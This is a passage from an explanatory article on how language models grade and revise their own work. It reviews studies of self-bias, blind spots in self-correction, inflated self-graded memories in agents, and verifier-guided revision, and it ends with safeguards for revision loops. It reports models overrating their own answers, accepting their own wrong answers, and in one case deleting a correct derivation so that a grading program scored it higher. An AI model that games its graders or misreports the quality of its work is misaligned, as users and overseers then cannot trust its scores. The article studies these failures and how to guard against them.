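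A loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions inflates the score even when m = 0, so the growth in self-bias doesn't by itself show that the revisions drifted towards the grader's errors. The same applies to another test in the paper, in which LLaMA2-7B chose the best of k independent translations. Its self-bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32, as expected from the winner's overestimate.

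A separate test comes closer to isolating the effect of a model's own style. GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too low on average. After each model paraphrased them, its self-bias rose. The paraphrases were less accurate, but the models rated them as improvements.

The loop sometimes helped. In a task that required a text to use about 30 given concepts, GPT-3.5 covered all of them in about 2% of cases at first and about 20% by the fifth round. Missing concepts are easy to spot, and GPT-3.5 had left out many. Its estimate of its own performance still rose much faster than its actual performance.

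### Finding faults without help

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether models can find the faults that a revision should fix. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. In the basic test, a model could revise its answer over five turns without feedback and decide when to stop.

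Pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. When the researchers gave two of the models the full checklist, without saying which criteria their answers had missed, the results were very different:

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no checklist | Fifth turn, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% |

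The models could evidently make many of the necessary changes but failed to identify them. The size of the improvement is less meaningful because the checklist was also used to grade the answers. Some criteria may reflect a particular examiner's preferences, which a capable writer could not have guessed. An answer can also meet all ten criteria and still have other faults.

Lee and colleagues also tried telling models about only half of the criteria their answers had to meet. The models corrected those points but still struggled with the rest, so good feedback on some faults did not lead them to find others.

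Revision can also make correct parts of an answer wrong. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third turns, 19.1% of graded items went from right to wrong and 8.1% went from wrong to right. These are probably checklist items, since only about 8% of the model's full answers passed. After its first turn, the model reasoned much less and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

Some results were better than the averages. In law, without feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may find more of the faults in their own answers.

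Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether a model misses a fault because it lacks the knowledge or because the fault is in its own answer. He inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The 64.5% that Brilliant cites is the average of this measure over 14 open models without reasoning training. It is a relative drop rather than a failure rate, so a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%.

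These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but didn't use it. Tsui traces this to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets he examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while two of the three datasets for reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The three main test sets contain only faulty answers, so they can't measure how often the same prompt would make a model change a correct answer.

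Most of the inserted errors came from outside the model being tested, and may be easier for it to recognise than its own. When Tsui collected errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so hiding authorship helped far less with real mistakes than the 64.5% might suggest. Some of the missed errors may reflect missing knowledge.

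### When an agent reuses its own grades

A self-grade can also affect later tasks. Some AI agents grade their own answers, store them with the scores, and consult them when a similar task comes up. The agent then builds on its earlier work, much as a revision builds on a draft.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models accept their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31%, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they did not check correctness the same way for each.

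They then tested whether other graders could correct the scores that Claude Haiku 4.5 had stored. A useful grader should agree with the truth and should not repeat the errors in the original scores. The last column gives the correlation between stored scores and truth after correction, which was 0.22 before:

| Grader | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the original errors | Stored scores after correction |
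|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, repeated answers | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Grader that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The panel of three had the same bias as the original scores, even though its members came from a different company. Even the best weighting of the three, chosen using the right answers, reached a correlation with truth of only 0.42. When all three accepted an answer, it was right 21% of the time. The first row shows that a grader whose errors are unrelated to the original ones can still be too poor at telling right answers from wrong ones to be useful.

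The error correlations overstate how far the graders share blind spots. A grader's errors are positive when it accepts wrong answers and negative when it rejects right ones. Two graders that make both kinds of mistake therefore have correlated errors even if they never influence each other and share no weaknesses. If half of the answers are right, and each grader independently accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the correlation is 0.21. The last column of the table is better evidence because it measures whether the correction worked.

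Grade inflation can compound when an agent reuses answers it has accepted. Asadolahi and colleagues model an agent whose error rate is e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with flawless memories, p is the share of its trusted memories that are wrong, and κ is how much wrong memories raise the error rate. They measured κ at about 0.38 in an agent that writes database queries. Suppose e₀ is 40%, and the agent accepts 90% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones as trusted memories. If wrong memories had no effect on new answers, 23% of the trusted memories would be wrong. With κ = 0.38, wrong memories cause more wrong answers, some of which the agent also trusts, and the share settles at 34%.

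The same agent shows that a flawed memory can still be useful. It answered 52.4% of queries correctly without a memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories, and 56.9% when a separate check lowered the scores of memories that were probably wrong. The check didn't use the correct answers, and about 90% of the memories it flagged were wrong.

### Evidence in favour of self-revision

Other studies find less bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. The instructions were ones a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. The program confirmed that each of 85 drafts broke an instruction and that a small edit fixed it without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original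 conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

Authors rejected 15.3% of these valid edits, compared with 20.4% for the other models. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of −12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign that authors defend their drafts. Only one of the 39 rejections by authors was because the author preferred the original. In the others, the author objected that the edit was inadequate or damaged something else, such as a limerick's rhyme scheme.

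The comparison between families is less reliable because the differences mostly reflect how strict the other models were. Models from all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits to their own drafts, while the rejection rate for the other models judging the same drafts ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models because stronger ones break too few of these instructions, and they acknowledge that self-preference may be greater for style or argument, where a program can't determine whether an edit is an improvement.

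This finding is compatible with inflated scores. Every edit in the main test was good, so the test could detect a model defending its draft by rejecting good changes, but not one accepting bad changes, as happens in a drifting loop. As in best-of-n, a model's general preference for its own work need not affect its choice, because it wrote both versions.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, provide more direct evidence that a loop can choose good revisions. Their method, UCoE, doesn't ask a judge for an overall impression. It builds a small program that combines scores on separate criteria, such as correctness and completeness, and a different model from the writer supplies those scores. UCoE works as follows:

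1. It takes sample answers and makes copies with one known fault each, such as a missing part or an unsupported claim.
2. It tests several candidate programs on these pairs and picks the one with the highest accuracy on the type of fault it detects least well.
3. For each task, the program identifies the weakest criterion in the draft, and the writer makes one small repair.
4. UCoE keeps the draft unless the revision's score is higher by more than a set margin.
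5. From time to time it proposes a new program, which replaces the old one only if it does better on such pairs.

To check these decisions, the researchers used a separate critic model that had played no part in building the program or in choosing revisions. It compared each revision of a writing task with its draft, and ties counted as half:

| Writer | Decision | Revisions | Critic preferred the revision | Average change in critic's score |
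|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Kept | 158 | 70.9% | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rejected | 309 | 51.5% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Kept | 95 | 69.5% | +0.19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Rejected | 375 | 51.9% | −0.04 |

The program could therefore tell better revisions from worse ones, although it also rejected many good ones. It kept so few revisions that the average gain over all tasks was only 0.07 points for the smaller writer and 0.04 for the larger one, on a scale from 1 to 10. The critic is also a model, so it may make some of the same errors as the program.

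Across six benchmarks, another model preferred UCoE's answers to the same writer's unrevised answers 59.0% of the time for the smaller writer and 57.2% for the larger one. Revision guided by an ordinary judge did worse than no revision, at 48.0% and 46.9%, mostly because of one benchmark of long conversations. So using a separate model as the judge was not enough by itself.

Most of UCoE's gain came from making specific repairs to current answers and deciding whether to keep them. Evolving the program contributed less. On one benchmark, UCoE scored 58.3%, compared with 56.6% when the program was never updated and 50.8% without the repairs.

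UCoE can still be wrong in the way the one-round model describes. In one case, the program flagged a correct step in a derivation. The writer then deleted almost everything except the final answer, and the program gave the shorter version a higher score for correctness and kept it.

### What the designs compare

These studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Grader | What happens to a revision | Main comparison |
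|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Same model as the author | Always replaces the draft | Model's scores and human scores |
| Xu, Zhu and colleagues | Same model as the author | Replaces the draft if its score is higher | Model's scores and reference scores |
| Lee and colleagues | None within the loop | Replaces the draft until the model stops | Pass rates with and without criteria |
| Guey and Bougault | The author or another model | One decision about a valid edit | Rejection rates |
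| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Tested program run by another model | Replaces the draft if its score is higher by a margin | Critic's view of kept and rejected revisions |

The two studies from 2024 measure score inflation, which can occur while quality rises. In the one-round model with m = 1, the grader's error grows by 0.98 and quality still improves by 0.22. Inflation is therefore a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't prove that the final answer is worse than the first.

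The UCoE test measures whether the revisions that a loop keeps are better than their drafts, which matters most to a user. But UCoE revises each answer only once, so the test can't show whether its program would stay reliable over five or ten rounds, when the writer has had more chances to find the program's weaknesses. A good test of drift would run the same loop with different graders, give every version to human raters, and compare the results after each round.

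### Safeguards for revision loops

**Fresh context.** The simplest safeguard is to grade each version in a new conversation, without the earlier drafts and comments. The best evidence for this is the copy of GPT-3.5 whose scores stayed close to those of the human raters. However, that copy's scores had no influence on the essays. If a loop used them to decide which revisions to keep, it would also select for that copy's errors. A new conversation also doesn't fix a grader's persistent errors, including the leniency that *Verification Mirage* found. The models Tsui tested missed most of their real mistakes even when someone else appeared to have made them.

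One model can write the comments while a second model grades the versions and picks which to keep. If the comments don't affect the second grader's errors, its drift is zero. In the one-round model, replacing a grader with m = 1 by such a grader raises the gain in quality only from 0.22 to 0.28, but it reduces the growth in the grader's error from 0.98 to 0.28, so the main benefit is a more accurate score. The benefit is smaller if the two models overrate the same things, as Asadolahi and colleagues found with their panel. This is a reason to test a second grader on revisions from the actual loop, not only on ordinary answers.

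In these studies, feedback worked best when it was based on facts the model didn't supply. Looking up evidence corrected most of the inflated memory scores. In the translation experiment, a program with access to the correct translation showed GPT-4 where its errors were, and within two revisions the human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1. A developer rarely has a correct answer to compare with, but may have tests, source documents or a list of requirements. *WinSyn* (2026), a system that generates questions for testing business software, combines several of these safeguards. It uses separate prompts for the critic and the generator, separate runs of the model where possible, and a fixed program instead of the critic to decide whether the result passes. Such a check protects only the properties it covers, and revisions made to pass it may damage others.

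**A separate rule for stopping.** A model's decision to stop is weak evidence that the answer is good. In *RefineBench*, models typically stopped after three or four turns, when most of their answers still failed. Other loops keep revising without evidence of a fault. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes GPT-4o repeatedly rewriting its own instructions this way, with each version looking new because the wording had changed. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that repeated revision of research abstracts quickly settles into wording the model prefers, and points out that this stability doesn't establish quality. A fixed cap on the number of rounds is crude, but it limits how much drift can accumulate.

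A loop can save its first draft and compare it with the final version before returning an answer. The comparison needs a new grader or new evidence. If the loop accepts only revisions that score higher, the final version already has the highest score, so reusing the loop's scores would always select it.

In the earlier example, where the average revision lowers quality by 0.5 and m = 1, the final version after five rounds is on average 0.27 worse than the first draft. If an independent grader then scores both versions, with a normal error of standard deviation 1 on each, and the loop returns the higher-scoring one, the answer is on average about 0.3 better than the first draft. If revisions are neutral on average, the same comparison raises the gain only from 1.1 to about 1.2. The comparison is therefore most useful when the loop has been lowering quality, which the developer can't tell from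 the loop's own scores.
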